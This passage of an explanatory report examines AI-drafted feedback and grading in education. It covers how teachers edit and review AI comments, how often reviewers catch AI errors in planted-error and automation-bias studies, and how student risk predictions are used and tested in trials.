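Suppose a student's program is badly broken, and an instructor edits the AI's feedback to invite the student to office hours. GPT-4o generates several rules that could explain her edit. The software applies each rule to the original comment and selects the one whose result is closest to her version. It then shows her the rule in a fixed when-then format: "When the code has severe issues and the feedback lacks an office-hours invitation, then add one."

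Deciding when the rule should apply is the hard part, because her edit shows what she wanted to add but not whether she wanted it for every student, for those with broken code, or only for this one. ValiAssist therefore lets her inspect the rule before she uses it. She can see which words in the code or comment the software used as evidence, change the condition, or give examples of what she means by "severe issues". The software also warns her if the rule conflicts with one she has already accepted. After she applies the rule to the other comments, the software highlights the text that triggered each change so that she can accept or reject the revision.

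Tang and colleagues tested this with 16 people who had programming and teaching experience. Each used ValiAssist and a comparison version with rules in plain English. The researchers then checked a sample of 88 approved comments against each participant's own rules. Comments approved with ValiAssist satisfied 91% of the rules, compared with 57% for the plain-English version. In a separate task, participants repaired rules that the researchers had deliberately made faulty. The repaired rules gave the right result in 77% of test cases with ValiAssist and 32% with plain English.

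ValiAssist gave participants better control rather than more speed, since they didn't approve significantly more comments with it. One participant wrote five plain-English rules, never went back to them, and kept accepting comments that broke most of them. With ValiAssist, the same person paid attention to mismatches and made small edits by hand. Even so, five of the 16 participants preferred to write rules in plain English, which gave them more freedom.

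The 91% figure measures whether comments followed the instructor's wishes, not whether they were true. In an earlier study of a prototype, 12 participants created 83 rules. They used 34% of the rules to ask for shorter comments and 24% to tell the AI not to give away the answer. They used only three to ask it to name or explain an error in the student's code. The AI's comment telling Amira to discuss the drawbacks of groynes would satisfy both of the popular rules, since it is short and doesn't give away the answer.

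Rules can also pick out the wrong comments. The researchers tested ValiAssist's rules on 240 cases where they had already decided whether the comment needed changing. Of the comments the rules picked out, 72% needed changing (precision), and the rules caught 69% of all the comments that did (recall). Plain-English rules caught almost every comment that needed changing, but their precision was only 61%. ValiAssist ran on GPT-4o, and a current model may do better. Still, a careless rule can affect the whole class, not just one student as a careless edit would, so the instructor needs to check the results before she confirms them.

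This was a lab study in which participants spent about half an hour with each version, and no students were waiting for the comments. It is unclear whether instructors would keep their rules in order over a full term.

### Why one teacher switched off automatic return

Steven Swanson, who teaches engineering, built an AI grading tool after two days of field trips left him with about 450 ungraded assignments. The tool drafted a grade and a comment for each one, and it could return both to the student before Swanson had reviewed them. He removed that feature in April 2026 and explains why in *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (Swanson, 2026).

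A student came up to Swanson, pleased with an encouraging comment that had led the student to redo and resubmit an assignment. Swanson had never seen the comment. He found nothing inaccurate in it, and it had worked by the usual test of feedback, since the student improved his work. But the student thought the encouragement came from his teacher. Swanson decided that students shouldn't receive a comment as their teacher's judgment unless the teacher has made that judgment.

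The comment was accurate, so better accuracy wouldn't have solved this problem. A clear label saying that software wrote the comment and no teacher had read it might have solved part of it. The student wouldn't have been misled, although he might also have been less motivated. Swanson wants teachers to tell students that AI drafts the comments and to review those comments. For him, review means checking the student's work against the rubric and taking responsibility for the result.

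The instructor stopped returning AI feedback to students automatically and now uses a dashboard, where he can edit, override, reject or return each draft in one pass. He says this is still fast. The tool has sometimes taken off points for work it missed, usually because a screenshot was cropped or the handwriting was faint, and students have come to him to get the points back. He has noticed that they challenge the AI's grades much more readily than they would his.

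This is one teacher's account, and another teacher might be content to send students accurate comments on daily exercises without reading the comments first. But his objection applies to an institution that wants to automate feedback, however well its system performs in tests. If students believe that a teacher has read their work, the institution has to make sure a teacher has read it or tell students that no teacher has.

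### What a review record should hold

A teacher who deletes a false sentence has helped one student. If the software saves what she did, the department can also use her correction to decide what to fix and where to keep checking. For the comment on Amira's essay, a useful record would look like this:

| What to record | Entry for Amira's essay | What the department can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's draft, with the versions of the model and rubric | Advice to discuss the drawbacks of groynes | Which set-up produced the error |
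| The comment the student received | The same comment without that advice | How much of the draft survived |
| The reason for the edit | False: the fourth paragraph covers this | Whether teachers are fixing errors or adjusting style |
| The reviewer | Her geography teacher | Whether the edit rate depends on who is checking |

The reason for an edit matters because very different edits look alike in a count. On Tutoria, Borchers and colleagues found that one teacher replaced "Congratulations!" and an explanation with a blunt remark that the answer was generic and incomplete. Another edit changed an English comment into a Portuguese one. The first edit suggests that the AI misjudged the answer, while a single instruction about language can fix the problem behind the second.

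A trial of AI tutoring shows how a department could use recorded reasons for edits, although it covered chat messages during maths lessons rather than comments on submitted work. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025), 17 tutors approved, edited or rewrote every message that an AI drafted for pupils at five British secondary schools. They changed 926 of the 3,617 drafts (26%). When the team sorted the edits by purpose, 44% adjusted the pace, often because the AI kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience, and about 20% adjusted the tone. A developer can use this breakdown to decide what to improve, which would not be possible with the edit rate alone.

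A department needs the reviewer's name because teachers edit at very different rates. Across 1,349 drafts on Tutoria, nearly half of the 117 teachers never changed a word, while the tenth who edited most changed about two-thirds of what they reviewed. Some of that spread arises because many teachers reviewed only a handful of drafts. Even so, if edits fell from one term to the next, the cause could be a better AI or a different set of teachers. The department also needs the model version. Tutoria moved from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3 while it was collecting these drafts, and Borchers and colleagues didn't analyse the two models separately, so readers can't tell from the overall figures which one teachers corrected more.

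With enough review records, a department can see on which rubric items reviewers often disagree with the AI. In the Michigan trial, assistants kept nearly all of the AI's judgments on some items and often reversed them on others. Lu and colleagues recommend using these disagreements to find items that need clearer wording. They also suggest showing assistants the agreement rate for each item so they know where to focus.

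Records of past edits can also help predict which drafts a teacher will want to change. Borchers and colleagues trained models to do this using only the text of the AI's drafts. Given one edited draft and one unedited draft, the best model ranked the edited one as more likely to need editing about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, though the plausible range was wide (54% to 77%). Such a model predicts what teachers tend to edit, not whether a comment is correct. Teachers tended to edit longer drafts and shorten them, so the model may flag a long, correct comment and pass a short, false one.

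Drafts that nobody changed are the hardest to interpret, because a teacher who accepts a comment doesn't necessarily agree with it. The tutoring trial reported only five factual errors, or 0.1% of all messages, but the tutors found those errors when they reviewed the messages they had edited or rewritten. That review would not have found any errors they had missed in the 2,691 messages they approved unchanged. A department that wants to know how often its AI is wrong has to have someone reread a sample of the comments sent unchanged, alongside the student's work.

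## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of the AI's mistakes and miss many others, even when they know the AI can be wrong. In tests so far, they caught from under a third to about four-fifths of the errors, depending largely on the kind of error. Most of these tests concern marks or figures rather than written comments, and some involve no teachers.

### What a high acceptance rate can hide

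Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 comments and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. Teachers review every draft and catch half of the wrong ones. The other 25 reach students, so 2.5% of the released comments are wrong. This rate is the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss.

The department can't see either of those numbers. It sees only that teachers changed 25 drafts and accepted the other 97.5%. Assuming that teachers never change a correct draft, very different situations produce this acceptance rate:

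| Wrong drafts per 1,000 | Share that teachers catch | Drafts changed | Wrong comments released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | All | 25 | 0 |
| 50 | Half | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | A quarter | 25 | 75 |

A high acceptance rate may mean that the AI is accurate or that the reviewers are inattentive. A reviewer can also have good reason to accept a draft that differs from her first impression. Teaching assistants in the Michigan trial told Lu and colleagues that the AI's suggestions identified student mistakes the assistants had overlooked.

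A department can distinguish between these explanations by planting errors. Someone alters some drafts so that they are definitely wrong, mixes them in with the ordinary ones and counts how many the reviewers correct. If reviewers catch half of the planted errors and change 2.5% of the ordinary drafts, the AI's real error rate is probably about 5%. This assumes that they rarely change correct drafts and that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. The test also needs a fair number of planted errors, because if reviewers catch 10 out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Before students see the feedback, the software has to remove any planted errors that reviewers missed.

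Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, ran a similar test on AI scores for teaching videos, not student work. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored the videos without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each criterion and rated how much they agreed. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the participants that the AI could be wrong but didn't tell them about the changed scores.

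The experts rejected 44% of the planted scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They also rejected 10% of the AI's correct scores.

If teachers reviewing the 1,000 comments did as well as these experts, they would catch 22 of the 50 wrong comments. They would also object to 95 correct ones, so most of their corrections would be unnecessary. The department would see an acceptance rate of 88.3%, almost the same as the 88.7% of AI judgments that the Michigan assistants kept. The assistants may have caught far more of the errors than these experts did, but nobody can tell from their acceptance rate.

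### The Greek teacher experiment

Reviewers might miss errors because they trust AI too much, or because any suggested answer is hard to ignore, whatever its source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separated these causes in an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. The experiment covered marks but not comments.

Each teacher saw one exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers varied two things at random:

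- **Who gave the mark.** Some teachers read that a colleague had given it, others that an AI had.
- **Which way the mark was wrong.** For some teachers, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested 5 was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too generous.

Teachers then entered their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

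When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.4 points off on average if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.6 if they thought it came from an AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between teachers, subjects and counties, the AI label added 0.3 points to the error (plausible range about 0.1 to 0.5), or 22% of the error under the colleague label.

When the mark was too generous, teachers ended up 1.9 points off if it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.8 points off if it was labelled as the AI's. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the results are too uncertain to rule out an effect of the label in either direction.

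Teachers stayed close to the suggested mark whoever had supposedly given it, which is a bigger problem than the 22% that has attracted the most attention. Even with a list of the correct answers, they closed on average only about half of the 3-point gap between the suggested mark and the fair one when the suggestion was too harsh, and less than 40% when it was too generous. The experiment can't measure exactly how strongly the suggestion influenced them, because no group marked the exercise without one. Some teachers may also dislike giving a mark as low as 2, but that can't explain the harsh case, where the fair mark was higher than the suggested one.

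If this also holds for feedback, warning teachers not to trust AI addresses the smaller part of the problem, because a wrong draft from a colleague would mislead them too. But an AI, unlike a colleague, can give every teacher a draft for every piece of work.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* also highlights the finding that younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers were the most likely to defer to a harsh AI mark, though the paper presents this more cautiously. The label clearly affected each of these groups, but some groups' estimates overlap with their counterparts', so the differences may be due to chance.

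The paper's explanation is also shaky. Goulas and colleagues link most of the effect to teachers seeing a harsh AI as competent. But they asked for these opinions after the teachers had marked the work, and they report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both cases.

Each teacher marked only one exercise and was told whether each answer was correct. The researchers point out that the ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue of real marking might make teachers defer more to the AI or judge more independently.

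### Which errors reviewers catch

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested what affects whether reviewers spot an error, though not in education. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that they said an AI had extracted from company reports, but which the researchers had chosen themselves. Each participant checked ten figures, and the researchers measured performance on the last seven, four of which were wrong.

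Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors than those who only had to mark a figure as wrong, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. A school may care more about the missed errors, because those reach students. A teacher who has to write a new comment whenever she rejects a draft also has a reason to let a doubtful one pass, since rejecting it means more work. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, though they didn't test this.

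Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. Neither did whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, although the researchers had expected this to affect people's trust in the AI.

The researchers had surveyed 1,230 of the participants about their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors. They also rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making reviewers more sceptical would improve their work.

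The type of error made the largest difference to how often participants caught it. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules to notice.

The false comment on Amira's essay is probably one of the easier errors to catch. Judging whether an argument deserves the top level of a rubric is more like applying the reporting rules. A reviewer's knowledge of the subject also limits what she can catch, however carefully she reads. One video in the EduPanel study placed the copying of DNA at the wrong point in cell division. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. They would presumably have accepted the same mistake in an AI comment.

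Studies disagree on whether reviewers catch harsh or generous errors more easily. The Michigan assistants found it easier to correct the AI when it was too strict, and the Greek teachers ended up further from the fair mark when the suggestion was too generous. But the EduPanel experts caught 51% of the scores that were too high and only 40% of those that were too low. A department that plants errors should therefore include both kinds.

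### Judging the work before seeing the AI's view

One remedy is to have reviewers reach their own judgment before they see the AI's. Jisc's participants did this through dual marking, and New Zealand's exam authority uses blind marking, in which human markers don't see the AI's score. The evidence for this remedy comes mainly from outside education. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgment.

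*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that, in one-off decisions, automation bias was reduced more reliably by measures that interrupt automatic acceptance, such as hiding the AI's answer until people have given their own, than by explanations. But three such measures failed in a study where 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The measures did least for people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that, in earlier work, people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. If teachers have to comment before they can see the AI's draft, a teacher with a pile of essays may write "good structure" on each one just to get to it.

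The EduPanel experts all scored the videos before they saw the AI's scores, and they still failed to reject more than half of the planted errors. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI's score was a planted error, and only about one in six of those revisions moved towards the AI's score. This suggests that judging first can protect the final mark even when the reviewer doesn't notice the AI's error. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores first, so it can't show how the experts would have done in that order.

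None of these studies compares the two orders with teachers reviewing feedback on student work. The protection may also be weaker for comments than for marks because, as with dual marking, a teacher's first notes may not cover the details in the AI's draft.

### Showing the AI's reasons

In tests with tutors and teachers, written explanations from the AI tended to make them accept more of its mistakes.

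Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 gave its own verdict, which was right in 80% of the cases that participants saw. The results for the trained tutors were:

| What the tutors saw | Tutors wrong when the AI was wrong | Tutors wrong when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
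| No AI verdict | 52% | 25% |
| The verdict alone | 66% | 21% |
| The verdict with written reasons | 75% | 16% |

The first row shows that these cases were hard, since tutors got about half of them wrong without any help. When the AI's verdict was wrong, seeing it made tutors less accurate, and written reasons lowered their accuracy further. But the reasons also persuaded them to accept more of the AI's correct verdicts, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. They also took longer, about ten seconds per case instead of six. Highlighting the relevant words, without written reasons, had no clear effect on how often tutors followed the AI.

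Accepting every one of the AI's verdicts would have given 80% accuracy, but the tutors averaged no more than 73% in any condition. They overrode so many correct verdicts that their review made the results worse overall. An institution should therefore measure how often reviewers make correct output wrong, as well as how often they catch errors.

In *Smarter Together*, Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026) found a similar trade-off among 14 maths teachers in Singapore. The teachers could see an AI's marks with either a short summary of its reasons or a detailed account that set out the rubric and marking guidelines. A tag showed whether the AI's confidence was high or low.

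Teachers changed 57% of the wrong marks they looked at and kept 95% of the right ones when the AI's marks came with detailed reasons and a high-confidence tag. They changed 69% of the wrong marks but kept only 64% of the right ones when the marks came with short summaries and a low-confidence tag. One teacher said the AI's mark seemed likely to be correct because the AI was using the correct rubric. The study included only 14 teachers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Two of its three authors work for Geniebook, an education technology company.

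Explanations may help reviewers catch the AI's mistakes if they make checking quicker. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. A comment that quotes the sentence it criticises would save Amira's teacher effort, but a paragraph on why her essay lacks balance would still leave the teacher to search the essay for the missing point.

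*How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025) is a larger test of explanations, registered by the team that ran the Greek experiment. The team planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers and show them no AI mark, an AI mark alone, or an AI mark with a short reason. The registry entry lists no results.

### Training and smaller review loads

Training for reviewers remains mostly a proposal. Monash Business School reported in August 2026 that the Greek experiment's team was developing a course for teachers on overseeing AI. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, said it isn't enough to tell people AI can be wrong, and that training has to show them how and when their own judgment is likely to fail. The EduPanel result supports the first point, since the experts were warned and still missed most of the planted errors.

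Uma and colleagues propose regular practice on a mix of correctly and wrongly marked work, much as pilots train for autopilot failures. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who started with three wrong figures weren't more careful as a result, but nobody told them afterwards which ones they had missed. A practice session could give teachers that information. It could also show a department what share of errors its teachers catch, because the organiser knows where the errors are.

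There is even less direct evidence for smaller review loads. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks. But the study explored how people experience the task and didn't compare the share of mistakes they caught under heavy and light loads.

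Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people checking facts online put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. If teachers do the same, much of the time they spend on drafts the AI is confident about may achieve little. A department could instead ask them to read fewer drafts more closely.

*Closing the Loop* (2025) describes a programming course system that reduces instructors' workload by sending them only the cases where students found the AI's hints unhelpful. Its developers argue that instructors avoid complacency because they already know something went wrong. This is plausible, but the developers haven't tested whether those instructors catch more errors. The system also depends on students noticing bad advice, so instructors may never see a wrong hint that a student believes.

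## How are estimates of student risk used to decide who gets help?

Staff use student risk estimates to choose whom to contact, and software can use them to decide when a student gets a hint and how much it reveals. The estimates are usually better than chance at identifying students who will struggle. But in most randomised trials, acting on them has helped students little or not at all.

### Wang's four gates

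Wang's study of AI feedback combined student risk estimates with written hints. The data came from an introductory programming course in autumn 2025, in which software tested students' code and those who failed could try again. Wang took 2,993 failed submissions from 215 students and trained models to predict persistent failure, meaning the student's next two attempts at the exercise would also fail.

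In Wang's design, a hint must pass four checks before a student sees it. Suppose a student, Leila, writes a function to average a list of numbers, and it crashes when the list is empty.

1. The timing gate decides whether Leila gets a hint now, given her risk of persistent failure and the number of students the course can support.
2. The evidence gate limits the hint to what the records show at that moment, such as her code, the tests it failed and her earlier attempts.
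3. The assistance gate sets how explicit the hint is. At low risk, the hint asks her to predict what her function does with an empty list. At medium risk, it reminds her that a program can't divide by zero and suggests one small step. At high risk, it points to the line that does the dividing and suggests the smallest useful change.
4. The verification gate checks that the hint has all its required parts and that any code it quotes appears in her program. Unresolved cases go to a person.

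The third gate reserves explicit help for students who seem unlikely to manage without it. Wang cites research by Bastani and colleagues on school mathematics, in which unrestricted AI help improved students' practice but lowered their later performance without the AI.

Wang tested the system only on past records, so no student received the new hints. For real use, Wang proposes that instructors first review the risk estimates, the evidence behind each hint and the escalation levels, which set how explicit the help becomes as a student stays stuck. Before any student sees the hints, raters who don't know which version of the system wrote them would judge whether they are correct and helpful and whether they give away the solution. Selective automation would come only after local validation. A classroom trial would then compare the system with ordinary feedback and test students again, without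 help, two to four weeks later.

### How well the predictions and hints held up

Wang measured the predictions with ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random failed submission that led to persistent failure than to a random one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The model that did best on the data Wang used to compare models scored 0.681 on students it had never seen, with a plausible range of 0.585 to 0.741. At that score, it ranked about two in three pairs correctly.

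That average covers large differences between the course's labs. For a second model, which used each student's history across exercises, ROC-AUC ranged from 0.175 in one lab to 0.720 in another. At 0.175, the model puts more than four in five pairs in the wrong order, so its alerts would mostly go to the students who need them least. Some of these labs had as few as 20 submissions in the test, and the lowest figure may be partly due to chance. An instructor who saw only the overall figure would still have no reason to check that lab.

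The hints had more basic problems. Wang had a small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, write four versions of a hint for each of 136 failed submissions, 544 hints in all. The model could quote the student's code as evidence, but only 16 hints contained a quotation that matched the code exactly. The software allowed one attempt to repair the rest, then removed 484 references that it still couldn't verify.

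After that, 519 of the 544 hints (95%) had all the required parts: an observation, a next step and a way for the student to check her own work. This figure measures only form, so a hint that contains all three parts can still be wrong. Deleting a false quotation can also leave behind advice based on it. A larger, current model would probably quote code far more accurately than this 2024 model. The verification gate would still need testing, because one of its safeguards was never triggered. Wang had planned more cautious hints for cases where several versions of the risk model disagreed widely, but none of the 136 cases reached that level of disagreement.

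### Counting failures worked as well as the model

Course staff can follow up on only a limited number of alerts, so Wang compared methods by how many persistent failures each would catch with a fixed number of alerts. The data covered 555 submissions from 42 students, and 222 of the submissions were followed by persistent failure. The simplest method counted how many times in a row the student had failed and put the longest runs first, without using a model.

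| Alerts | Caught by the student-history model | Caught by the best single-submission model | Caught by counting consecutive failures | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 11 |
| About 56 | 38 | 34 | 47 | 22 |
| 111 | 62 | 66 | 75 | 44 |
| About 278 | 148 | 152 | 129 | 111 |

With 111 alerts, counting caught 13 more persistent failures than the student-history model and raised 36 false alarms, compared with the model's 49. These numbers come from so few students that the gap could be partly chance. But unlike counting, the model costs money and needs explaining, so it should have to perform better. Here it clearly did so only when the course could follow up half of all failed submissions.

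The count works for ranking students, but a fixed rule based on it could work badly. Nearly every student in this data had already failed twice in a row, so an alert at that point would have caught 99% of the persistent failures but flagged 98% of the submissions.

An institution can instead start from staff time. If a teaching assistant has three hours a week for follow-up and each conversation takes 15 minutes, she can handle 12 alerts, and the system should send her the 12 most urgent. A longer list would identify more students at risk, but she would have to skip some conversations or rush them. Alerts on a short list are also more likely to be right. Three-quarters of the student-history model's first 28 alerts were right, compared with 56% of its first 111, though the list of 28 missed more than nine in ten of the persistent failures.

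The number of alerts can still vary when a risk cut-off is set in advance. Wang chose a cut-off that would have selected the riskiest fifth of submissions from one group of students. It selected 17.8% of submissions from the next group, while another model's cut-off selected 22.0%. In a course with 1,000 failed submissions a week, those rates would produce 178 and 220 alerts.

Universities face the same limit with their advisers. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes an adviser at a public college who will need a month to work through a list of forty students, arranging meetings, tutoring and help with money. ACSES's *Promising Practices for Equity Practitioners* (2024), a guide from an Australian centre for student equity, estimates that sending just an email and text message takes under 15 minutes per student, including the time spent finding the students. It suggests selecting students who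 have clicked on the course website 15 times or fewer by the third week, which is an even simpler rule than Wang's count.

Limits on staff time also delay help. At the University of East Anglia in England, students got an email in week 7 if they had attended less than 60% of classes in the first five weeks. A staff member told evaluators that a higher cut-off would be better but would mean more work for advisers, according to TASO's *Improving student wellbeing using analytics* (2026). TASO is a British charity that tests what works in higher education. One student said that after missing two weeks of classes, you start to feel you can't go back.

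### A prediction is not a diagnosis

Leila's high risk score doesn't show why she is stuck. She may not know what an empty list is, she may have misread the exercise, or the exercise may be badly written. In one of Wang's models, the most useful information was which exercise the student was on, and another model showed a similar pattern. To a large extent, the models had learned which exercises are hard. If half the class has high risk scores on the same function, the instructor may do more good by rewriting the instructions than by sending hints.

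A model that predicts one kind of trouble can also be useless for predicting another. Wang built three models to predict whether students would succeed on a different but related exercise within a week, and all three did worse than chance, with ROC-AUC between 0.303 and 0.433. A student who gets past one exercise has not necessarily learned what she needs for the next, so an estimate of her success on one is of little use in predicting her success on the other.

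Universities risk a similar confusion when they treat low attendance as a sign of poor wellbeing. Northumbria University compared two ways of finding students at risk, a wellbeing survey at enrolment and a computer estimate of whether the student would continue. The estimate used student records, attendance, library use and logins. At least one method identified 3,093 students, but both identified only 261 of them, or 8%. A student at East Anglia said a call with a wellbeing adviser hadn't helped much because the adviser dealt with immediate problems, while the student's difficulties were academic and long-standing.

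*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that a forecast of a student's results helps only if someone acts on it, for example by providing tutoring or money. Staff still have to find out what kind of help the student needs.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

The US state of Wisconsin has the longest record of what happens when schools act on risk estimates. From 2012, its Dropout Early Warning System gave schools a yearly estimate of each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, family income and race. School counsellors mainly used the estimates to decide which pupils needed attention as they entered high school.

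*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) analysed nearly ten years of data from a Wisconsin system that rates pupils' risk of not graduating on time. The system sorted pupils well. About 97% of those it rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high-risk and about 90% of pupils statewide.

To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the high-risk cut-off. The system might label a pupil with a 78% predicted chance of graduating but not one with a 79% chance, although their predicted risk is almost the same. If the label led to extra help and the help worked, labelled pupils should have graduated more often. They did, by about 5%, but the plausible range ran from a 2% fall to a 12% rise, so the warnings may have helped a little or not at all.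 The comparison also provides little evidence about pupils far below the cut-off, who had the most to gain.

Perdomo and colleagues think it plausible that schools didn't know what to do with the scores. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first but didn't require it, and its guidance could have been better. Restricting the analysis to schools that actively used the system did not make the result any clearer.

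Perdomo and colleagues also found that Wisconsin may not have needed risk scores for individual pupils. Information about a pupil's school and district predicted dropout almost as well as the full set of data, and five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in the state. They argue that the state could have sent help to struggling schools instead, at lower cost, and raised graduation by at least as much.

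This argument assumes that help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. It also depends on how segregated Wisconsin's schools are, and the researchers warn against applying it to places such as New York City. A struggling pupil in a successful school would get no help under such a policy. But it gives any institution a second simple rule to test a risk model against, alongside Wang's count of failures.

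### What newer trials found

Most recent trials test cheap messages to students. In March 2026, TASO reported three randomised trials at English universities and found no measurable effect on students' engagement with their studies in any of them. The University of Staffordshire trial included 2,277 first-year students, and those in the treatment group got a phone notification if their attendance fell below 60%. Their attendance afterwards was no higher than that of similar students who got no notification, although a data error meant that some never received the second message. At Northumbria, emails didn't make students more likely to seek support, whether a survey or a computer estimate had identified them.

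The East Anglia trial supports a narrower conclusion than TASO's summary suggests. One group of low-attending students got an email of about 700 words, and the other got one of about 100. More students acknowledged the short email (28% against 8%), but attendance in that group was no better. Because both groups got an email, the trial can't show whether sending one is better than sending none.

A German university tried sending students warning emails based on their predicted chance of dropping out. *Keeping an Eye on Students* (Berens, Henao and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect on average. Students who had been active before the warning signed up for up to two fewer exams and got slightly better grades, while inactive students didn't respond. In more structured degree programmes, the chance of dropping out rose slightly. *FragSte* (Berens, 2025), which appears to be the registry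 entry for the same trial, dates it to 2018 and 2019.

The evidence for more personal contact is also weak. Wonkhe's *Learning analytics are a part of the what works toolkit* reports that in earlier British trials at Nottingham Trent and Sheffield Hallam universities, adding a phone call to the email made practically no difference to engagement. The largest test of intensive help involved 10,946 low-income or first-generation students at 11 American universities. For three years, each student in the programme had a dedicated adviser who helped them plan a degree and received an alert when the student went off track. Arnold Ventures' *Long-Term Follow-Up of a Randomized Controlled Trial* reports that after six years, 70% of students had a degree whether or not the university had offered them the programme.

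In some trials, using risk estimates to decide which students to help has kept more of them enrolled. *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention* (Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman, 2021) reports a trial across 4,000 schools in Guatemala, where a warning programme cut dropout by 9%, or 3 percentage points, in schools that followed it, at under $3 per student. Herodotou and colleagues (2020) tested motivational contact with students who had a 31–40% predicted chance of completing, and significantly more of them stayed on.

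Studies without random assignment tend to be more encouraging. In *Stabilising Learner Trajectories*, Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani (2025) evaluated a large university whose support team used daily AI estimates of student risk when deciding whom to contact. They matched 1,859 students who got support with similar students who didn't. The supported students failed fewer courses and earned higher grades, but it wasn't clear that they finished their degrees sooner.

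Matching accounts for what the university has recorded, such as earlier grades and risk scores, but not for how determined a student is, as Susnjak and colleagues acknowledge. If determined students are more likely to accept help, they will do better than their matches even when the help has no effect. The big American trial avoided this problem and found no effect from three years of advising, so the matched results are a reason to run a randomised trial but aren't enough to show that the help works.

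The same caution applies to a programming course at Monash University in Australia. In *Learning Analytics for Early Identification of At-Risk Students and Feedback Intervention*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one year's students and used it on the next year's, where its ROC-AUC stayed above 0.8. That is much better than Wang's 0.681, but the model predicted failure of the whole course, which is an easier target. Staff emailed the students at risk, and within two weeks over 30% of them visited activities they had previously ignored. Some would presumably have done so anyway as the term went on.

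### The students at highest risk may respond least

A 2024 randomised trial at Curtin University in Australia may help explain why accurate predictions often fail to help students. Staff contacted first-year students who had made little early use of the course website. Curtin's *One size doesn't fit all* reports that students who had almost entirely disengaged did not benefit, and that those at medium risk were more likely to withdraw after getting support.

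The university presents the withdrawals as better-informed decisions that saved students fees and stress. That may be right, since a student who leaves early can avoid paying for a course she would have failed. But the withdrawal figures alone would look the same if a call from staff had convinced some students that they didn't belong there. Patricia Vermillion Peirce, who leads the trials programme, suggested that some of the disengaged students may not answer calls from unknown numbers, according to Times Higher Education's *Beyond saving*.

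The inactive German students didn't respond either. If staff start with the students at highest risk, most of the help may therefore go to students whom that kind of help can't reach. Staff need an estimate of who would benefit from a call or an email, and a model trained to predict failure doesn't provide it. An institution can get closer by contacting a random half of the students at each level of risk and comparing their results with those of the other half.

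The help itself may also be too weak. *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment* reports a randomised trial of a well-established, comprehensive support programme for 2,528 students in two disadvantaged school districts. The programme's overall effect on graduation was small and statistically insignificant. If a comprehensive programme does little to raise graduation rates, predicting more accurately which students should get an email is unlikely to raise them much.

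### False alarms, labels and students nobody flags

Seven in ten of the Wisconsin pupils labelled high-risk graduated on time, mainly because the label covered pupils with a predicted chance of graduating as high as 78%. Some may have graduated because they received help after a warning, and a system that works well will always produce some warnings that look like false alarms for this reason. In Wisconsin, however, an effect of around 5% can explain only a small part of the 70%.

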